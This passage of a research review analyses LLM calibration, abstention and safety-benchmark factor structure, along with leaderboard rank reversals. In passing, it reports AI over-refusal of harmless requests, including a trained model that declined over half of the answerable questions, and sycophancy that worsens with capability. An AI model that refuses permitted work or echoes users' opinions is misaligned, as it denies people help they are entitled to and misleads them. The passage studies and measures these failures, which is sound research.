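The first three correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, but factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. A ranking by factuality therefore differs much more from the other three than they differ from each other. Noise in the factuality ratings could also lower these correlations, but only if it were severe. If the other ratings contained no error, the reliability of the factuality ratings would have to be as low as about 0.4 for a true correlation of 0.95 to appear as 0.6.

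Factuality in this study concerns something close to the failure that Kirichenko and colleagues observed, in which a model invents the missing part of a problem and then reasons correctly from it. This is narrower than whether statements about the world are true.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

A model could also express low confidence in a doubtful answer without abstaining. Researchers usually judge stated confidence by two numbers, and lower is better for both.

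For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps. Bins with more answers count for more:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c_i in an answer and the outcome z_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

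Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that a more accurate model can do better on both without knowing any more about its own errors. Suppose a model has the same confidence q in every answer, and its accuracy is a. Then:

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If two models are always 90% confident, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, the results are:

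| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The second model looks far better calibrated, although neither model's confidence scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. At any constant confidence above 50%, the Brier score falls as accuracy rises. ECE falls until accuracy reaches the stated confidence.

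The second model's better scores matter to users, because someone who takes "90% sure" at face value will be less badly misled by that model. But these scores are not evidence of self-discrimination, which a model needs to abstain on the right questions.

### Thinking and stated confidence

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and asked each model how likely its answer was to be right. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

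Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUC (0.72 against 0.64). The reasoning model had the higher AUC in all 12 comparisons across the two factual datasets. Two of those comparisons are doubtful, because the published tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode, probably through a copying error. In the other ten, the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.10.

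Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the thinking itself. Calibration improved steadily as the chain of thought went on. It got worse when they removed steps such as trying alternatives and backtracking, and ordinary models became better calibrated when examples led them to think in the same way.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models voiced uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models, but that the confidence of both groups was about equally well calibrated.

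### Matching models on accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested how many calibration advantages survive once accuracy is equal. Their method, Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE), matches two models in three ways:

- Instance-aligned matching keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the total.
- Distribution-aligned matching keeps every answer but reweights those of the more accurate model. To bring 80% accuracy down to 60%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 2. The two models that are always 90% confident then tie on both measures, as they should.
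- Candidate-aligned matching has both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains the answers of both.

The researchers compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), where B stands for billions of parameters. They also compared reasoning settings within Qwen3 (8B and 32B) and both sizes of GPT-OSS. Two of the five datasets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, test factual knowledge. The other three, GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, mainly test reasoning. The researchers measured confidence in three ways, including asking the models how confident they were.

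A reversal occurs when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after matching. In comparisons of large and small models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the measure and the type of matching. In comparisons of thinking and non-thinking modes, it reached 65%. Chance would give 50%, so in the worst cases the raw ranking predicts the matched ranking no better than a coin toss.

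Those two maximums probably exaggerate the problem. Three pairs of sizes and five datasets give 15 comparisons per setting, so 53% would be 8 of 15. Three ways of measuring confidence, two scores and three types of matching give 18 such rates, and the highest of 18 will be high partly by chance. But most individual reversals were fairly stable. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, the typical reversal persisted about 92% of the time.

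Matching can also make a well-calibrated model look bad. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, and another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both have an ECE of zero. Distribution-aligned matching lowers the first model's accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 80%, so its ECE rises to 0.20. A reversal therefore shows that the ranking depends on how one treats accuracy, but not that the matched ranking is correct.

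The reweighting doesn't affect the AUC, which compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. The AUC gains that Yoon and colleagues found are therefore stronger evidence than their ECE gains. Yang and colleagues tested only open models and did not settle whether a better matched score leads to better abstention.

### Uncertain reasoning, definite answers

Thinking seems to improve self-discrimination a little, yet it often reduces abstention. Both effects would make sense if thinking also lowered the threshold for answering. In AbstentionBench, reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't abstain on the unsolvable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues found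 that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a similar combination when Qwen3 models checked texts for hallucinations. With thinking on, the models caught more hallucinations and were less likely to answer "uncertain".

However, the two groups of studies used different questions. Yoon and colleagues asked questions that all had answers, even if the model might not know them, while most AbstentionBench questions had none. Doubting one's memory and recognizing that a problem is incomplete could be separate skills. To settle this, researchers would need to measure stated confidence and abstention on the same questions, with thinking on and off.

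A model's stated confidence may depend partly on its threshold for answering rather than abstaining. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would go on to answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This was also true of reasoning models.

Developers can also train abstention directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for stopping once they had worked out whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the models still answered ordinary questions well, and their chains of thought became 44% shorter. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so the gain may be smaller on other benchmarks.

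Some training only makes a model more cautious. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained to abstain. It abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate component to decide which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a simpler confidence filter. Every answer came from the same model, so abstention improved with no change in reasoning or knowledge. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the system still scored below a program that always abstains.

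## Factor studies that include truthfulness and refusal

To find out whether more truthful models are also better at refusing or abstaining, we need a factor analysis of many models on tests of all these behaviours. Switching one model's thinking on and off can't show this, and the benchmarks in the earlier factor studies reward little besides right answers.

Two studies from late summer 2026 added safety benchmarks. One found three dimensions and the other two. Neither analyzed factuality, abstention and reasoning together, so neither settles whether reliability is a single trait.

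### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from 192 chat models to eight benchmarks. Five of these test whether a model refuses harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB). OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Health-ORSC covers health requests, and TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions. The response that counts as a pass depends on the benchmark, so a model passes by refusing on HarmBench but by answering on OR-Bench-Hard.

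The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight values of θ. They then ran a factor analysis on those values for the 134 language models that had a valid score on every item.

One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. For comparison, the single factor in the ten capability benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues explained 75%. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. The researchers settled on three:

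| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 and with truthfulness at 0.01. With 134 models, the second correlation could easily be as high as 0.18, but even that would be far too low for a common trait.

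Refusal strictness is the best-supported of the three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard fall between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same trade-off in 53 models, but they concluded that refusal and over-refusal need separate traits. They predicted held-out responses to pairs of benchmarks, using either one θ for both benchmarks or a separate θ for each. Separate values raised the AUC by 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal, more than for any other pairing of concepts. However, their equation assumes that a higher θ improves a model's chances on every item, so it can't represent two benchmarks that reward opposite ends of one trait.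 It would therefore favor separate traits here even if there were only one. The factor analysis, which allows negative loadings, put refusal and over-refusal on one factor.

### Two dimensions or three

Rivera and colleagues consider robust only the finding that there are at least two dimensions. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and no solution met the usual RMSEA threshold for model fit.

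Their two-step method also assumes that each item depends on a single trait, which would be wrong for a question that tests both truthfulness and refusal. To check this assumption, they fitted multidimensional IRT directly to about 5,000 items, letting each item depend on any of the traits. They estimated the item parameters on four-fifths of the models and calculated how probable the held-out models' responses were. The middle column below converts their results into the average (geometric mean) probability of a held-out model's actual response.

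| Dimensions | Average probability of a held-out response | BIC above lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 11,235 |
| 2 | 67.4% | 0 |
| 3 | 68.1% | 2,156 |
| 4 | 68.4% | 12,107 |

A third dimension improves prediction about half as much as the second did, and a fourth adds little. Two dimensions nevertheless give the best BIC. Each extra dimension adds a discrimination parameter for almost every item, about 5,000 in all, and BIC includes a penalty of 4.9 points per parameter. The third dimension improves the fit by about 22,600 points, which is less than its penalty of about 24,700.

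The gains look small because most of the uncertainty about a single response is unrelated to the number of traits. They are still far too consistent to be due to chance, because they add up over 677,000 responses.

Even in the one-dimensional fit, the single factor reflects how readily a model refuses requests rather than general safety. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench load on it at about 0.9 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64, so a model that scores high on it tends to refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones that look harmful.

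### What the truthfulness factor measures

The factor name "truthfulness" needs validation more than the others do. The researchers named the factors by looking at which benchmarks loaded on them, and they say in their summary of the paper that they "eyeballed" the names and that these need more validation.

Only two benchmarks define this factor, and they correlate at 0.52. If both load on it equally, each loading is about 0.72, and the factor explains only about half of the variance in each benchmark. One of them, Do-Not-Answer, tests refusal. It may also reward models for correcting false assumptions, which would give it something in common with TruthfulQA, but its questions don't test whether a model's statements of fact are true.

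TruthfulQA correlates with AHB at −0.56, so the models that did better on misconceptions tended to refuse fewer of AHB's harmful requests. The correlation of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that TruthfulQA is unrelated to refusal.

Capability could explain part of this. None of the eight benchmarks tests reasoning or general knowledge, so if more capable models are better at spotting misconceptions, the factor labeled truthfulness could reflect capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues gave reason to suspect this two years earlier in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, as a capability score. They then correlated it with the models' scores on various safety benchmarks.

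The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated with capability at 0.81. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so TruthfulQA was at least as good a capability test as most of them. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety.

We can't assume that result carries over, because Rivera and colleagues had models write out their answers and scored them by similarity to reference answers. TruthfulQA had already grouped with reasoning in one factor study and with instruction following in another, and those studies also used different formats. Adding a few reasoning benchmarks to the eight would show whether the truthfulness factor still appears.

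Some properties related to honesty do not improve with capability. Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy, or repeating a user's opinion back as the answer, got worse as capability rose. Sycophancy scores, where higher is safer, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. For calibration, the result depended on the measure. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, as expected, because it improves with accuracy even when a model's confidence is uninformative. A measure similar to expected calibration error (ECE) correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

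Noise is a less likely explanation for the near-zero correlation with refusal strictness. When Rivera and colleagues collected responses from some of the models again, a typical model's result changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items and 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. But if the changes are random, they mostly cancel out over TruthfulQA's 817 items and would typically move a model's total score by less than 2 percentage points.

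### Separating traits from scoring methods

A factor can also come from the way researchers score responses. This table arranges the eight benchmarks by what they test and what scores them:

| What it tests | Language model as judge | String matching | Other trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | AdvBench | Do-Not-Answer |
| Over-refusal | OR-Bench-Hard | | |
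| Contextual harm | | Health-ORSC | |
| Truthfulness | | | TruthfulQA |

Each column contains exactly the benchmarks that make up one factor. Rivera and colleagues don't report testing whether the scoring produced the factors, so this is an inference from the list of scorers in their paper.

String matching could have such an effect because it looks for fixed wording, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". A model that refuses in unusual words will lose points on every benchmark scored this way, so AdvBench and Health-ORSC will correlate even if they test different things. This explanation is weaker for the last column because its two scorers have less in common. Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier, while TruthfulQA uses a measure of text similarity.

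Psychologists have a standard check for this problem. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share either one. To separate the two effects, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

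Suppose they measure refusal and truthfulness, each once with a language model as judge and once with multiple-choice questions. That gives four tests and three kinds of correlation. The figures are invented:

| Pair of tests | If traits matter more | If scoring matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different scoring | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Different traits, same scoring | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Different traits, different scoring | 0.1 | 0.1 |

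The eigenvalues are 1.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.3 in both cases, so parallel analysis would find two factors. An analyst who trusted the benchmarks' names might call these factors refusal and truthfulness even if they reflected the judge and the multiple-choice format.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, two measures of the same trait should correlate substantially. Second, that correlation should be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, it should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method. If scoring matters more, the same-trait correlations in the invented data fall short of the third requirement by 0.2 to 0.6.

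The eight safety benchmarks allow only part of this check, because refusal of harmful requests is the only trait with more than one scoring method. AdvBench's factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65, so string matching and language-model judges agree to some extent. But the correlation for Do-Not-Answer's factor is 0.01. Either Do-Not-Answer tests something other than refusal, or its scorer affects the results more than its questions do.

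Desai and colleagues studied a larger set of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They tested whether two benchmarks correlate more strongly when they share a concept and when they share a scoring format. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.28 against 0.14 for concept. When they sorted formats into just two groups, language-model judges and everything else, the coefficient for format was 0.53 and the one for concept was slightly negative.

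These coefficients probably overstate the effect of scoring. In that comparison, every benchmark with a language-model judge tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench's multiple-choice test, lacks such a judge, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the topic. The SGBench test is better evidence of a scoring effect, because it grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of the other refusal tests and correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. But it is only one benchmark, and recognizing the safe option in a list may be a different skill from refusing when asked directly.

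Because Rivera and colleagues have released their data, a researcher could easily have one language model rescore all the saved answers to Do-Not-Answer, AdvBench and TruthfulQA, and then repeat the factor analysis. If Do-Not-Answer moved to the same factor as HarmBench, its link with TruthfulQA would have come largely from the scoring. If it stayed where it was, the link would have to come from the questions.

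### Reasoning and safety in BenchMIRT

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) includes the reasoning benchmarks that the other study lacks. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, fitted multidimensional IRT to the responses of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 items. Six are the Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, and the other ten come from a safety suite. The method had no information about which benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing, but it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

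In the published results, the safety benchmarks correlate negatively with the safety dimension, as low as −0.91. The sign of a dimension is arbitrary in multidimensional IRT, as in factor analysis, because reversing the sign of every θ and every discrimination on it leaves the predictions unchanged. The negative correlations therefore don't mean that safer models do worse on these benchmarks. The table below shows some of the correlations with the safety dimension reversed, so that higher means safer.

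| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | −0.21 |

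Most benchmarks correlate mainly with the dimension they were meant to measure. Some agreement is inevitable because each benchmark's items helped define the dimensions, so the exceptions are more informative.

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, yet it correlates about as strongly with reasoning as GPQA does. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, requires the model to keep track of who did what. A model can get this wrong because it relies on a stereotype about old people or because it confuses the two people.

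BBQ also implicitly tests abstention. Half of its questions are ambiguous. For example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is then asked who is strong. The right response is that the question can't be answered. Other versions supply the missing information. Ren and colleagues scored the two sets separately. Capability correlated with accuracy at 0.77 when the information was there and at −0.37 when it was missing.

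This is some of the most direct evidence that abstention and reasoning vary separately across models, but it is weak. With only 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0. A model may also fail an ambiguous question because of a stereotype rather than a reluctance to abstain. Still, a BBQ score that averages the two sets, like the one Desai and colleagues used, hides the difference.

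WMDP measures dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and less knowledge counts as safer. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly, so they score worse. The correlation of −0.89 means that WMDP is close to a reasoning test with the scale reversed. A low-capability model can score very well without any safety training.

Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items, 2,000 are jailbreaks, which here are harmful requests designed to get around a model's safety training. The other 250 are harmless and test for over-refusal. The harmful items depend mainly on the safety dimension, while the harmless ones depend more on reasoning. The overall score correlates with reasoning at only 0.14, largely because the harmful items outnumber the harmless ones eight to one.

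The two dimensions also help predict individual responses. BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass a held-out item 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method using only the model's average on the benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out items.

All 100 models were released by March 2025, so the study excludes Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which provide most of the evidence on how thinking affects abstention. Newer training methods may have changed how reasoning and safety correlate, and Ai2 doesn't claim that its dimensions apply to later models.

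### Why the studies count differently

The two studies share only one benchmark, HarmBench. BenchMIRT does not include TruthfulQA or any other dedicated test of truthfulness, so a truthfulness dimension was unlikely to appear. Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks, none of which tests reasoning.

BenchMIRT's safety dimension and the refusal strictness factor are probably much the same, since HarmBench correlates at 0.90 with the first and is one of the main benchmarks on the second. The other dimensions are harder to match. If the truthfulness factor mostly measures capability, the studies may have found the same two main traits under different names, plus a contextual harm factor that could come from string matching. If it does measure truthfulness, there are at least three traits, and each study missed one of them.

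Over-refusal shows how much the other benchmarks in a study matter. Answering a harmless request that looks harmful may take both a low readiness to refuse and enough reasoning to see that the request is harmless:

P(answers) = σ(θ_r − θ_s + d)

Here θ_r is the model's reasoning, θ_s is its refusal strictness, and a higher d makes the request easier to recognize as harmless. When d = 0, a model with average reasoning and strictness answers half the time. Either raising its reasoning or lowering its strictness by one unit increases this to 73%. An analysis without reasoning benchmarks would mainly reflect strictness, as with OR-Bench-Hard. One with six reasoning benchmarks could reflect reasoning, as with WildJailbreak's harmless items.

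The two studies can therefore report different numbers of traits without contradicting each other about the models, and neither number is a count of the traits that make up reliability. Both studies include many items on refusing harmful requests, but neither has a benchmark for abstention, which means declining to answer when the model doesn't know.

### How to test factuality, abstention and reasoning together

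No published study seems to have analyzed factual accuracy, reasoning and abstention together. Desai and colleagues come closest. They used benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and refusal, and counted TruthfulQA as a knowledge test. When they paired a knowledge benchmark with a reasoning benchmark, giving each its own ability parameter (θ) improved the AUC by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 improvement for a pair of reasoning benchmarks. Factual accuracy and reasoning therefore behaved like one trait. But the study had no dedicated abstention benchmark, and it compared benchmarks two at a time instead of modeling them all jointly.

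In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate one-trait model to each of six safety benchmarks. They argue that validating one safety benchmark against another makes little sense when the two target different harms.

A joint test would measure every trait with more than one scoring method, as Campbell and Fiske recommended. A minimal version could look like this:

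| Trait | Multiple choice | Written answer with a language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Pick the right fact, with no option to abstain | State the fact, with an instruction to guess if unsure |
| Reasoning | Pick the solution to a puzzle that needs no outside facts | Write out the solution |
| Abstention | Pick "can't be answered" over tempting alternatives | Point out that information is missing |
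| Refusal | Pick the refusal over a harmful reply | Refuse a harmful request |

A factor study of reliability should also measure refusal, even though refusal isn't part of the question. Otherwise, an analyst couldn't tell whether a model abstains because it detects that it doesn't know the answer or because it declines requests of all kinds.

Each unanswerable question would need an answerable version, such as the same puzzle with the missing number restored. The abstention score would be how often a model abstains on the unanswerable questions minus how often it abstains on the answerable ones. A model that declines every question would score zero, as would one that answers every question.

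Models also need to abstain when a question has an answer that they don't know, and researchers can study this in several ways. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses three methods with open models. In one, the model is given a scoring rule, such as 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 75% confident. In another, the model estimates how likely its answer is to be right. In the third, it sees its own earlier answer and chooses whether to give it or abstain. Caution would look like a trait only if the models ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious, under all three methods.

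The knowledge and abstention scores must come from different questions. A model that declines a question can't also get it right, so scores from the same responses would correlate negatively by construction. Researchers could split the factual questions at random, require answers on one half and allow abstention on the other.

A study also needs several kinds of abstention question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that no model consistently outranked the others across their 20 datasets, and results ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another. Abstention may itself consist of several traits, which a study that used only one dataset could not detect.

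For the analysis, researchers could use an IRTree or another method for handling skipped exam questions. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) applied one such method to a test with sections on mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. Ability strongly affected whether people responded to a group of mostly mathematical items, but was only weakly linked to whether they responded to the others. The relationship between knowledge and abstention might also vary by subject in language models, so the analysis should not assume it is the same for every topic.

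Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, suggest estimating a separate factor for each combination of trait and scoring method, using several tests of each combination, and applying Campbell and Fiske's requirements to the correlations between those factors. For the table above, this would mean eight factors and at least 16 sets of items. The approach corrects for measurement error without splitting each score into a trait part and a method part. The more obvious model does split scores this way, with one factor for each trait and another for each method, but they warn that such models often fail to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data that fit them perfectly.

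If reliability is a single trait, knowledge, reasoning and abstention should correlate with each other almost as strongly as two measures of any one of them do. Suppose two measures of abstention that are scored differently correlate at 0.8. A correlation of 0.75 between abstention and reasoning, also scored differently, would then support a single trait, while 0.3 would mean that abstention is largely separate. If the two measures of abstention correlated at only 0.2, the benchmarks would not yet be good enough to answer the question.

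## What a rank reversal is evidence of

Comparing two published leaderboards is much easier than running a joint study of factuality, reasoning and abstention, which would take thousands of new test results. Two leaderboards will almost always rank some pairs of models in opposite orders. Before treating these reversals as evidence of several traits, we need to know how many would occur if reliability were a single trait.

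### The reversal formula

Suppose many models take two tests, and their scores are normally distributed and correlate at r. If we pick two models at random, the chance that the tests put them in opposite orders is

share reversed = 1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

This follows from the standard result, given in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009), that Kendall's τ equals (2/π) arcsin(r). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ) / 2.

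The formula can be explained by drawing the two tests as arrows from the same point, with an angle between them whose cosine is r. The difference between two random models is then an arrow in a random direction. The tests rank the two models in opposite orders when this arrow points forward along one test and backward along the other. The chance of this is the angle between the tests divided by 180 degrees. When r = 0.8, the angle is 37 degrees, so the chance is about 20%.

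| Correlation between the tests | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.9 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but one pair in seven still reverses.

Suppose both tests measure exactly the same trait, each with a measurement reliability of 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. The scores then correlate at √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8, and about 20% of model pairs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so we would expect about 250 reversals even without a second trait.

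Each test is also more accurate than the disagreement between the two suggests. It correlates with the trait at √0.8, or about 0.89, so it puts about 15% of pairs of models in the wrong order. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, makes the general point that a benchmark's ranking agrees better with the true ranking than with that of a second benchmark of the same size.

### Correction for attenuation

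Measurement error pulls correlations toward zero. In 1904 Spearman published a formula that estimates what the correlation would be without error:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(measurement reliability of test 1 × measurement reliability of test 2)

If the observed correlation is 0.6 and both tests have a measurement reliability of 0.8, the true correlation is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. By the reversal formula, the two tests reverse 30% of pairs, compared with 20% if they measured a single trait. Perfect tests of these two traits would still reverse 23%, so the reversals in this case are evidence of more than one trait.

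The correction fails when the tests are unreliable. If the observed correlation is 0.3 and the estimated reliabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 1.34, which is impossible. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) reports this problem with two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn. Within 70 of 100 image classes, the formula returned a correlation above 1 or below −1.

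One proposal is to correct only when both measurement reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 500 cases, this more than halved the average squared error. With 50 cases and measurement reliabilities of 0.2, the method made no correction 87% of the time. Many factor studies of language models include closer to 50 models than 500.

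The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which is another reason to calculate them from different questions. Analysts also need an estimate of measurement reliability that includes error from the choice of questions, because asking the same questions again doesn't show how the scores would change with a different set.

### Why the leaders change places

Measurement reliability falls when a comparison includes only similar models, an effect called range restriction. Suppose the true scores of all models have four times the variance of the error, which gives a measurement reliability of 0.8. Among a group of leading models whose true scores are spread half as widely, the true variance equals the error variance. Measurement reliability drops to 0.5, and two tests of the same trait reverse 33% of pairs instead of 20%. If the leaders' true scores are spread a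 quarter as widely as those of all models, measurement reliability drops to 0.2 and the tests reverse 44% of pairs.

For a particular pair, what matters is the true gap between the models. A model that gets 70% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If two models each have that standard error on two tests of one trait, with independent errors, these are the chances that the tests disagree about which is better:

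| True gap between the models | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 46% |
| 2 points | 36% |
| 5 points | 7% |
| 10 points | Under 0.1% |

On real leaderboards, too, near-tied pairs of models change order far more often than pairs in general. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored hundreds of models on about half of the items in each of five benchmarks. Of all pairs of models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, 2.5% to 4.2% changed order, compared with 31% to 47% of pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other.

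The model in first place is also likely to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) ranked models on half of a benchmark's items and scored them on the other half. On LiveBench's language tasks, the top-ranked model scored 3.2 points lower on the second half. On telecom customer-service tasks, the drop was only 0.2 points. A model that leads partly because luck added a few points to its score will tend to fall on the next leaderboard, even if that leaderboard measures the same trait.

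Range restriction makes reversals more common even if there really are several traits. In the earlier example, reasoning and abstention correlate at 0.71, and a quarter of pairs reverse without any measurement error. Among models with half the spread in reasoning, the correlation falls to 0.45 and 35% of pairs reverse. We should therefore expect large changes in rank among the top models whether reliability is one trait or several. One example is the near-complete turnover in the top 1% when Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor.

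### Sampling, wording and scoring

Two models switch ranks only if something helps one more than the other, so a flaw that lowers every model's score equally can't reverse their ranking. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated what models would score on translated benchmarks if the translations had no errors. The scores would be higher, but the ranking would hardly change (a Spearman correlation above 0.999).

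Random variation in a model's answers can cause a rank reversal. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. The results imply that this randomness moves a single run's total score by less than half a percentage point. Scores on short tests vary much more. If a model has an even chance of solving ten of the 30 problems in a mathematics exam, its score will typically vary by about 5 percentage points from run to run.

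A small change in a model's total score can hide larger changes on individual questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 8B, but it got reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. Qwen 3 8B scored higher than its predecessor overall but lower in law. Scoring one answer per question detects such changes poorly. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it showed were within the noise.

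Rewording the questions mostly changes the order of models that are nearly tied. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini led GPT-4.1 by 94.9% to 94.0% on the original GSM8K problems, but GPT-4.1 led by 89.7% to 89.6% when scores were averaged over all the wordings. Faghih and colleagues also cite a study by Lunardi and colleagues in which paraphrasing lowered scores substantially but largely preserved the rankings.

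Prompt format can matter far more. Li and Ni compared 15 small open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with two. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with them. Across the four benchmarks, 16 of 270 model pairs reversed by more than chance could explain.

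Fifteen of those 16 reversals involved Llama 3.2 3B. On ARC-Easy, the examples cut its accuracy from 89% to 68%, but the loss disappeared when Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation. So a large and statistically solid reversal can occur because one model does poorly with one prompt format, and such a reversal isn't evidence of a second ability.

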